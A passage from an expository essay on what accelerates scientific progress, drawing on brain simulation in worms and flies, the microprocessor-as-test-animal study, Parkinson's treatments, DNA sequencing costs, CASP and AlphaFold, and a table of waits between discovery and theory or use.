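Current forecasts for the worm therefore rely heavily on recordings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes neural networks that Simeon and colleagues trained on the neural activity of 284 worms. The networks could forecast a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they did not use information about what the worm was sensing or predict its behavior. In one type of network, the error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the training data doubled, so more recordings would probably improve the forecasts.

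*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that infers a worm's changing shape from recordings of its neurons, then uses mechanics to calculate how the worm moves. To make this manageable, the model treats the neurons as independent of one another once the behaviour is known. It can therefore calculate movement from neural activity without explaining how the neurons produce that activity together.

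Both are largely statistical predictions, and critics worry that neuroscientists will settle for them. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces between the planets, those forces implied different laws of gravity for different samples of data. Researchers who model the brain with neural networks often hear the complaint that they are "replacing one black box with another". Thompson replies in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that whether a model is a black box depends on what the researcher wants to know, and that a model that seems unintelligible now may become intelligible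 as researchers develop better tools for studying it.

Forty years after its wiring diagram appeared, the worm was still an unfinished case.

### Simulating a fly

The next complete map of an adult brain was several hundred times larger. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published by a consortium in 2024, maps the brain of a female fruit fly. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the finished map has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections, not counting the weakest.

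Scientists can make up for what the map omits by assuming what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect motion in videos, letting the training set the unknown properties of the neurons and connections. The simulated neurons' activity matched recordings from real flies responding to movement, according to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). The match is evidence that the wiring and the task together largely determine what each neuron does. The approach works only where scientists can guess the task, which is easier for motion vision than for most of the brain.

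In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues made stronger assumptions and simulated the fly's whole brain. They gave every neuron the same properties and made each connection's strength proportional to its number of synapses, the contact points between neurons. They adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse, until sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then predicted which other neurons control feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of these predictions. So 72 years after Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, neuroscientists could make mechanistic predictions about a few simple behaviours.

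In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how far this method goes. They applied Shiu's settings unchanged to a newer map of 172,433 neurons, which includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and repeated each test on a network with the neurons' partners shuffled. Seven of the 15 pathways met criteria the team had written down beforehand, and failed them when the network was shuffled.

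The failures show what the map lacks. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the simulation it did not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, an electrical connection helps link the two, and the map records only chemical connections. When the researchers added a substitute by hand, the pathway worked. Some successes were only partial. A steering neuron passed by changing the drive to the legs on the correct side, but it could turn the simulated fly the wrong way. Real steering neurons work partly by reducing activity already under way, and the simulated network had none until it was stimulated.

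The simulation's error with smell was different. About 68 per cent of the simulated cells that encode odours for learning responded to a given smell, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength to bring the figure into a realistic range.

In their most striking result, the simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 per cent for a fly with shuffled wiring. But the researchers wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule calculated the turn by comparing the smell on the fly's two sides, and the network supplied a number for how attractive the smell was. When they removed the brain region that produces this number and fixed the number at a suitable value, the fly found the sources again. The real wiring mattered, but the experiment did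 not show that a fly's brain steers this way.

Other groups are connecting simulated bodies to the wiring. At the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, Mason McGill presented a model that connects the neurons of the nerve cord to a digital fly's 96 leg muscles and thousands of its sensory bristles. 许 reports that prompting the digital fly to walk left or right produced activity in its steering neurons similar to that in living flies, and that activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn.

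In September 2026, Google announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map led to a wave of internet videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined several in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not use the real wiring to connect sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber had learned one song and could not play others. In some projects, the programmers had trained so many extra components that the wiring hardly mattered. Mineault also notes that one fly's brain is wired much like another's, and that learning shapes the mammalian cortex far more than it shapes a fly's brain. Success with flies may therefore transfer poorly to mice or people.

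### A microprocessor as a test animal

Better maps and recordings will help only if neuroscientists can interpret them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested this by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understood completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon and mapped its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches. Jonas and Kording used the map to simulate the chip and recorded every transistor while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

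An engineer would explain the chip in terms of its modules. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of their methods would lead to such an explanation.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began by disabling a chip's transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study brain damage. It found 1,560 transistors that were each needed to start all three games tested, 1,565 that were needed for none, and 186 that were needed for only one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only one game happened to need during start-up, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the result that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

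Next they looked for transistors whose activity varied with what was on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. A few seemed to respond to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of those they examined was directly involved in setting that brightness. Their activity probably changed between stages of the game for other reasons.

Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors produced rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation and carried little information about it. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region improves forecasts of activity in another. It correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But when the chip was running the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

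The last method summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing only about them wouldn't tell you how the chip runs a program. An analysis of part of the wiring was similarly misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several "types" although the chip has only one physical kind.

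Jonas and Kording were not sure what would have made the chip easier to understand, but they thought a better theory would most obviously have helped, because someone who knew that the chip contained adding circuits could have looked for them. Cleaner experiments would also have helped. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. They also wanted analysis methods that look for modules built from smaller ones. More wiring data would not have helped, since they already had all of it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) calls the chip the clearest demonstration of the gap between mapping a structure and explaining its function.

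The study divided neuroscientists. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains evolved, contain many backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, and their software cannot be separated from their hardware. Jonas and Kording agreed that a chip is unlike a brain, but argued that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It is small and behaves the same way every time, and they could observe and alter every part.

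Some of Sejnowski's differences suggest the methods work less well on brains than on chips, since a backup circuit can hide the effect of damage. Others suggest they work better, since brain areas are more specialised than the chip's transistors and damage to an area may reveal more about its role. The methods can also improve. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* argues that disabling parts one at a time is a poor guide to what each contributes, because local damage affects the whole network. The microprocessor study shows that results which look meaningful in a brain could be accidents of the method, but not how often they are.

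With the chip's wiring map and the known behaviour of a transistor, researchers could run the games and predict the effect of breaking any part. This meets the milestone of mechanistic prediction, and it doesn't require knowing what a register is. Fly researchers also have a wiring map, but they do not yet know the rule each kind of neuron follows.

### Treatments from partial mechanisms

Doctors can treat Parkinson's disease without an explanation of the whole brain. James Parkinson described the disease in 1817. In 1957 Arvid Carlsson and colleagues gave rabbits a drug that depletes the brain's chemical messengers, which left them barely able to move. Levodopa, which the brain converts into the messenger dopamine, got them moving again. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz found that people who had died with Parkinson's disease had very little dopamine in the parts of the brain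 that help control movement. Dopamine can't pass from the blood into the brain, but levodopa can, so doctors could use it to replace the missing dopamine. The FDA approved levodopa in 1970, ten years after the discovery in patients. Imatinib took 16 years from the discovery of the fused protein to the drug.

Researchers designed this treatment from knowledge of one link in the causal chain. Nobody knew why the dopamine-producing cells die, and levodopa does not stop them from dying. After years of treatment, many patients develop involuntary movements. The Transmitter uses the drug's side effects to show why knowing even one link is useful. A program might predict how well a patient is responding from side effects such as headaches, since both follow from taking the drug. But a painkiller would remove the headache without making the Parkinson's symptoms worse, so the program's forecast would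 be wrong.

Deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through an electrode implanted in the brain, owes more to luck. Surgeons were already treating severe tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after testing the spot with electricity. In 1987 Alim-Louis Benabid and colleagues in Grenoble reported that rapid pulses to the same area could suppress tremor without destroying the tissue. Research on mechanisms later suggested a better target for other symptoms. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong showed that destroying a small region called the subthalamic nucleus relieved Parkinson's-like symptoms in monkeys, and surgeons began stimulating it in patients a few years later. The FDA approved the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in 2002.

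Neuroscientists still disagree about how the pulses work, including whether they mainly silence the target, excite the fibres leaving it or disrupt an abnormal rhythm. Even so, in 2025 the FDA approved a system that detects this rhythm in the brain waves at the electrode and adjusts the pulses accordingly. The rhythm tends to be stronger when a patient's movement is worse. It may turn out to be a by-product, like the rhythms in the microprocessor, but it can still guide the treatment as long as it rises and falls with the symptoms.

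## What sped these fields up?

The search for a sickle cell treatment restarted when geneticists could afford to compare the DNA of many people, and Parkinson's surgeons got a better target from experiments on monkeys. These cases suggest that cheap measurement and animal research may speed up a science, but a tool that came just before one breakthrough may have been in use for decades in another field without producing any. We therefore need to check each possible accelerator against a case where people had it and it did not help.

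### Cheaper measurement

Few measurements have become cheaper as fast as reading DNA. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, produced the first reference sequence of the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that this sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The often-quoted $2.7 billion is what the United States spent on the whole project, including new technology, genetic maps, other species' genomes and research on ethics.

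A good draft of a human genome cost about $14 million by 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which uses the institute's figures, puts the cost at $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. The price fell 180,000-fold in those 21 years, halving about every 14 months. If it had halved every two years, roughly the pace of progress in computer chips, it would have fallen only about 1,400-fold.

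Treatments came much more slowly. In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the US part of the project, predicted that the next 20 years would bring gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and cancer treatment tailored to the molecular fingerprint of each tumour. In an essay reviewing that forecast, Markov Bio found no blockbuster drugs of this kind for the common diseases Collins named, and cited an estimate that only about 7 per cent of US cancer patients would benefit from drugs matched to their tumour's genes. Markov Bio argues in the essay for replacing much of today's biomedical research with machine learning, so it has a reason to stress the failures, but Collins himself wrote after ten years that the effects on medicine had been modest.

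Cheap DNA reading did help when a disease had a simple genetic cause or nobody knew which gene to look at. The studies that led to BCL11A, the target of the sickle cell treatment Casgevy, depended on inexpensive chips that check selected letters in many people's DNA. In common diseases, finding the genetic variants involved was only one of several slow steps. If a treatment takes 36 years from early research to approval and reading DNA accounts for two of them, making that step free and instant would still leave 34 years.

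### Shared data and blind tests

Protein structure prediction has a clearer record because researchers measured progress on one scale for decades. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme could refold by itself, which implied that a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence could save months or years of laboratory work.

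In 1971 crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, with seven entries. It now holds more than 225,000, according to *Conformational ensembles for protein structure prediction*. Journals and funders eventually required scientists to deposit their structures there, so a newcomer could use the results of thousands of laboratories.

By the early 1990s several groups believed they were close to predicting protein structures, but their methods did poorly in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of the successes were probably "postdiction", meaning predictions of structures the researchers already knew. John Moult and others therefore started CASP in 1994, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished or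 unfinished. Entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction.

The main score, introduced in 1998, is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids in the prediction that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If these are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is their average, 70. Lupas and colleagues say a score around 20 is close to random, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

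In the first contest, predictions for proteins unlike any in the archive were essentially random. Entrants improved over the next four rounds, mostly by getting better at finding distantly related proteins whose structures were known, but then made little progress from 2002 to 2016. Meanwhile, several groups were working on a clue to structure in the sequences of related proteins. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. But two amino acids that both touch a third also tend to change together, even if they don't touch each other. From about 2010 researchers could separate direct from indirect links by analysing all the pairs at once, and by 2017 neural networks did this much better.

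Scores then rose quickly. The average on the hardest class of targets went from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, according to *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022). In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 on that class, and its median across all targets was 92.4. This came 49 years after the archive was founded and 26 years after the first contest.

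The hidden answers mattered most when the result looked too good. Before the assessors knew which team had made the predictions, one of them said the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years, so nobody could have looked up the answer. They solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point. Everyone had also agreed beforehand on what counted as success. In materials science, by contrast, the A-Lab team and its critics were still arguing after publication about what made a compound "new".

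However, the contest also had hidden answers and a clear target during the 14 slow years. Researchers could see from blind tests which methods worked, but they also needed enough data and a method that could use it. CASP added RNA structures in 2022, and entrants tried the kinds of neural network that had succeeded with proteins. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that in 2024 nearly all RNA predictions were poor when no related structure was available, and the networks did no better than older methods. RNA may be harder to predict, but they think the likelier reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general-purpose AI agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could consult databases,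 and much less accurately when they couldn't.

Outeiral and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 2 and similar programs also reveal how a protein chain reaches its final shape. They used 170 proteins whose folding other researchers had studied in the laboratory. Some fold in a single step and others pass through intermediate shapes. The researchers tried to identify which kind of folding each protein undergoes from the series of shapes a program produces as it refines its prediction. Using AlphaFold 2's series, they were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple rule based only on the chain's length was right about 66 per cent of the time.

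The program was not built to simulate folding, so this isn't a failure at its task. Lupas and colleagues say that whether a solution must include understanding is a matter of semantics, but they agree that how a protein folds, moves and recognises its partners remains unsolved. The difference matters under the milestones used here, so the mechanism of folding still counts as unfinished, even though shared data and blind tests greatly sped up statistical prediction.

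### The right unit

Biologists knew about DNA long before they accepted that it carries heredity. In the early twentieth century the chemist Phoebus Levene worked out that DNA consists of four kinds of unit, now written A, C, G and T. Rough measurements suggested equal amounts of each. Levene proposed that the units formed a block of four, and many chemists came to think of DNA as that block repeated over and over.

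A molecule that repeats one block of the four letters could hardly carry genes, which have to differ from one another. A chain of ten units built this way can have at most 24 different sequences, one for each order of the letters in the block. If the letters can come in any order, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or more than a million. Proteins, with 20 kinds of amino acid, seemed far better suited to carrying genes.

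This is why the 1944 experiment by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty convinced fewer people than it might have. They had shown that an enzyme that destroys DNA stopped their extract from changing the bacteria, while enzymes that digest protein did not. The biochemist Alfred Mirsky objected that a trace of protein might remain and cause the change. The experiment led Erwin Chargaff to measure the proportions of the four units accurately. By 1950 he had found that these vary between species, which ruled out a fixed block of four. In human DNA, A makes up about 30 per cent and G about 20.

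In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase studied a virus that infects bacteria, labelling its DNA with radioactive phosphorus and its protein with radioactive sulphur. The next generation of viruses inherited at least 30 per cent of the phosphorus but less than 1 per cent of the sulphur. Most biologists then accepted DNA as the genetic material, about eight years after Avery's experiment, although Hershey and Chase's left more room for protein contamination. The most likely reason is that chemists no longer thought of DNA as the same block repeated over and over. Some of the delay also came from biologists who doubted that bacteria had genes like those of other organisms.

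Researchers took only 13 years to get from the double helix to the complete genetic code, once they saw the order of DNA's letters as the thing to study. Drug companies later hoped for a similar gain when they began to focus on single proteins. Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist and former investment analyst who runs a biotechnology company, described this change to Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. In the 1960s, pharmacologists studied how living tissues responded to different drugs and inferred from this that a receptor existed. By the 1990s, a drug target was usually one protein made from one gene.

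Testing drugs against a single protein is precise, and for some diseases a single protein is the right target. But Scannell points out that many psychiatric drugs bind to several receptors, with no simple relation between the pattern of binding and the effect on patients. Testing a drug on heart tissue was slow, but it measured many of the drug's effects at once. Companies that screened for the strongest binding to one protein often learned about a drug's other effects too late to fix them.

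### Simple organisms

The virus in Hershey and Chase's experiment was a bacteriophage, or phage, which researchers had chosen because it multiplies quickly. Mendel could grow about one generation of peas a year. Fruit flies produce a new generation in less than two weeks, can be kept in milk bottles and have hundreds of offspring. In 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan, in whose laboratory Sturtevant later drew the first gene map, found a male fly with white eyes instead of red. Morgan bred it with red-eyed females and then crossed their offspring. The grandchildren included 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males and 782 white-eyed males, but no white-eyed females. The simplest explanation was that the eye-color gene lies on the X chromosome, of which males have only one copy.

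Phages are faster still. One phage can enter a bacterium and release about a hundred copies within half an hour. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer used phage mutants that could not grow on a certain strain of bacteria. When two different mutants infected the same cell, they occasionally swapped segments and produced a normal phage. Benzer could detect even very rare swaps by spreading millions of offspring on a plate of that strain, where only the normal ones made clear spots. This showed that swaps happen within a gene, so a gene is divisible and contains many separate sites.

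In 1961 Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues used the same phage gene to show that cells probably read DNA in groups of three letters. Inserting one or two extra letters ruined the gene, because it shifted every later group. Inserting three close together often restored it, because only a short stretch was garbled before the original grouping resumed.

These results transferred to people because flies, phages and humans share the basic machinery of heredity. Many results in medicine transfer less well. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell uses the term "predictive validity" for how closely the ranking of treatments in a laboratory model matches their ranking in patients. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure were good models by this measure and led to good drugs. The models for Alzheimer's disease and advanced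 solid cancers are poor, yet researchers have used some poor models for decades.

A small calculation shows why a better model can be worth more than a faster one. Suppose a company tests N compounds on a model and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and true effects both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the chosen compound's true effect will on average be

ρ × m(N)

standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the average height of the best of N random scores. For 1,000 compounds m is about 3.24, and for 100,000 it is about 4.38. With a correlation of 0.4, the company can expect 1.30 from the smaller test and 1.75 from the larger. It could get the same 1.75 from only 1,000 compounds by raising the correlation to 0.54. Scannell's own work, which uses a different calculation, likewise suggests that a gain of about 0.1 in the correlation can be worth a hundredfold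 increase in testing.

Simplicity helped geneticists because they could see the result of each cross by counting. The roundworm has few neurons, but that does not make it easy to measure what each connection does, and its behaviour is still unpredictable.

### Money and scale

The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project were both meant to do what no single laboratory could. The genome project had a goal that anyone could check, a sequence of about 3 billion letters at a stated accuracy. In 1988, before most of the money was committed, a US National Research Council committee that included early sceptics reviewed the idea. It recommended spending $200 million a year for about 15 years, and starting with maps, better technology and the genomes of simpler organisms before sequencing the human genome. The project followed much of this advice. It finished in about 13 years, and NHGRI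 reports that the US share came to $2.7 billion against a planned $3 billion. Competition spurred the project as well as money. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome first, and the public project then brought its deadline forward.

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with European Union backing, a ten-year plan and an expected budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. Henry Markram, who led it, had said in 2009 that this was possible within ten years. But there was no agreed way to tell whether such a simulation was right, and neuroscientists did not know the rules that most of its parts should follow.

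In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened to boycott it. An independent mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015, finding that the project had raised unrealistic expectations. It recommended a new leadership structure and a stronger focus on shared tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced useful brain atlases and a computing platform, but no working simulation of a human brain.

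Comparing the two projects can't show how much their budgets mattered, because they differed in almost everything else. Within neuroscience, large teams succeeded when they had a countable goal, as with the map of the fly's brain. Extra money paid for sequencing more DNA letters or mapping more neurons, but it could not supply a missing theory.

### More spending, fewer drugs per dollar

Drug research is the strongest evidence against the idea that better tools speed up a science. In 2012 Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, which describes progress in computer chips. During the same period, chemists learned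 to make and test compounds far faster, and the cost of reading DNA fell sharply.

The team proposed four causes. One is that new drugs have to compete with old ones that still work and have become cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a songwriter would struggle if every Beatles song were free and nobody tired of them. Scannell thinks this is arguably the most important cause, and notes that unbranded copies went from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 per cent. Regulators also demanded more evidence after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects around 1960, and rarely relaxed the rules afterwards. Companies got used to solving problems by adding staff and money. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a compound's chance of working in people.

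Only the last cause concerns how well scientists understand disease. A company that understood high blood pressure perfectly would still struggle to sell a new pill against captopril's cheap successors. The measure is also in dollars, not years, so it doesn't show that it took longer to get from mechanism to drug. The number of approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending rose.

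Since then the decline has stopped. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010, although the essay on Eroom's law describes a modest rise. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007, and half of the 46 had a rare-disease designation. Scannell links the change partly to genetics, which lets researchers build good laboratory models of rare diseases with a simple cause. But the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch has kept rising, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*.

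### Which accelerators have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for shared data, because proteins and RNA went through the same contest with similar methods but very different amounts of data. The evidence for simple organisms is the next strongest. They repeatedly sped up genetics, and drug research suggests they fail when results from them do not carry over to the system people care about. The evidence for finding the right unit is weaker. The dates fit well for DNA, but people can tell which unit was right only in hindsight.

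Cheaper measurement clearly produced more description, but there is good evidence of its effect on treatment only for diseases with simple genetics. Blind tests are very good at exposing false progress, but CASP went through years of slow progress despite using them, which suggests that they don't produce real progress by themselves. The evidence that money sped these fields up is the weakest, and it comes mostly from a few famous projects.

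No controlled comparison exists for any of these accelerators, because nobody can rerun the history of a science with one thing changed. They also tended to occur together. The Human Genome Project had a large budget, but its laboratories also drove down the cost of sequencing, practised on yeast, worms and flies, and agreed from 1996 to publish new sequence within a day.

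## What estimate do the cases give together?

Adding up the waits gives an implied rate, even though nobody can measure each accelerator separately. No published data set seems to do this, so the arithmetic below is an illustration from a few cases, not a research finding. Most of those cases come from biology and medicine, where progress may be unusually slow, so four from physics and engineering can serve as a check.

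### Reactors, transistors, steam engines and wings

The nuclear reactor took the least time. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. The split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. After n generations the number of neutrons is

N = N₀kⁿ

where N₀ is the starting number and k is the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite with cadmium rods to absorb neutrons. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, k reached 1.0006, at which the neutrons need about 1,160 generations to double. The pile had no cooling system or radiation shield, and it stood in a crowded city. Fermi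 had convinced Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, that the calculations ruled out an explosion, though the team still posted a man with an axe to release an emergency rod. This was designed control, four years after the discovery.

The transistor, a small switch and amplifier, is a less tidy case. It is made from a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity better than an insulator but worse than a metal. According to the Computer History Museum's *1931*, Alan Wilson explained semiconductors that year using the new band theory, which works out the energies that electrons can have in a solid. He attributed semiconductors' odd properties to impurity atoms. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, designed an amplifier on these principles, but it failed. The Computer History Museum's *1947* recounts that John Bardeen suspected electrons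 on the surface of the material were blocking the electric field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain studied these electrons, and in December 1947 they built a different device, with two gold contacts pressed against a slab of germanium, that amplified a signal up to 100 times.

Band theory guided the search and helped explain why Shockley's amplifier design failed, but the first transistor was a different device. IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* suggests that even its inventors probably missed a few details of how it operated. The transistor, which came 16 years after Wilson's theory, therefore counts only loosely as designed control.

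In the other two cases, which LeCun also cited, the device came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's first steam engine went up near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712. The Science Museum Group's *Newcomen Atmospheric Engine* traces its principle to seventeenth-century experiments, so Newcomen did have some science to work from, but nobody knew how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. Sadi Carnot answered this in 1824 by imagining a perfect engine that takes heat from a hot body and passes it to a cold one. The limit depends only on the two temperatures and is the same for steam, air or anything else. In modern form, with temperatures in kelvin, it is

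maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

For a boiler at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvin), the limit on efficiency is about 19 per cent. Some early engines were only 3 per cent efficient, according to the American Physical Society's article *June 12, 1824* (2009).

Carnot still thought that heat was a weightless fluid. Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, credits Rudolf Clausius with the first modern version of the theory, in 1850, 138 years after Newcomen's engine. Clausius combined Carnot's analysis with the conservation of energy. Engineers' trial and error had helped to make the theory possible, since Carnot's analysis depended, as Saslow points out, on James Watt's separate condenser, which gave the engine a distinct cold body.

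The aeroplane got its theory much sooner. Leonhard Euler's equations of the 1750s could in principle give the lift of a wing, but nobody could solve them. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Theories of Flight* concludes that theoretical analysis therefore played no part in the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. The brothers relied on experiments, and their own wind tunnel showed that much of the published data on wings was wrong. In 1918 and 1919 Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that engineers could use. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Work of Ludwig Prandtl*, it allowed accurate calculation of induced drag, which comes from the whirls of air that trail from the wing tips. For a wing of the best shape, the result is

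D = L²/(πA)

D and L are the drag and lift coefficients, which adjust for wing size and airspeed, and A is the wing's span divided by its average width. If L is 0.5 and A is 6, D is about 0.013, and doubling A halves D. An engineer could now compare two wings before building either.

### The waits side by side

The table combines these four with the main cases from genetics, medicine, materials science and neuroscience. Some of the intervals run from a working device or a known pattern to a predictive theory, and others from a known cause or mechanism to a use designed from it.

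| Case | Waiting for | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Theory | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Clausius's thermodynamics, 1850 | 138 |
| Nerve impulse | Theory | Galvani's report, 1791 | Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, 1952 | 161 |
| Strength of metals | Theory | Sorby's first micrographs, 1863 | Orowan's formula, 1948 | 85 |
| Heredity | Theory | Mendel's paper, 1866 | Genetic code deciphered, 1966 | 100 |
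| Powered flight | Theory | Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Prandtl's wing theory, 1918 | 15 |
| Many-gene traits | Theory | Fisher's paper, 1918 | None by 2026 | 108 so far |
| Worm behaviour | Theory | Wiring diagram, 1986 | None by 2026 | 40 so far |
| Transistor | Use | Wilson's band theory of semiconductors, 1931 | First transistor, 1947 | 16 |
| Nuclear reactor | Use | Discovery of fission, 1938 | First reactor, 1942 | 4 |
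| Landing-gear steel | Use | Orowan's formula, 1948 | First flight with an S53 part, 2010 | 62 |
| High blood pressure | Use | ACE identified, 1954 | Captopril, 1981 | 27 |
| Sickle cell disease | Use | Altered amino acid found, 1957 | Casgevy, 2023 | 66 |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | Use | Odd chromosome found, 1960 | Imatinib, 2001 | 41 |
| Parkinson's disease | Use | Lack of dopamine found, 1960 | Levodopa, 1970 | 10 |
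| Human insulin | Use | Genetic code deciphered, 1966 | Approval, 1982 | 16 |
| RAS-driven cancers | Use | Altered RAS genes found, 1982 | Sotorasib, 2021 | 39 |
| Cystic fibrosis | Use | Gene found, 1989 | Ivacaftor, 2012 | 23 |
| Huntington's disease | Use | Gene found, 1993 | None by 2026 | 33 so far |

Three of the four added cases took 16 years or less, and the fourth, the steam engine, took 138. A list taken only from biology and materials would therefore have leaned towards slow cases. The tides are excluded because their wait of about 2,000 years includes many centuries when hardly anyone worked on the problem.

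### How much the start date matters

As the drug studies showed, ivacaftor's wait is 23 years counted from the discovery of the gene, but 36 counted from the first growth in research on its target. The gap between the two counts varies from drug to drug, so no single correction would make all studies comparable. For sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug approved in 2013, McNamee and colleagues put the first growth in research on its target at 1986, and other researchers cloned the virus's genome in 1989. Its two waits are 27 and 24 years, a gap of three years compared with ivacaftor's 13.

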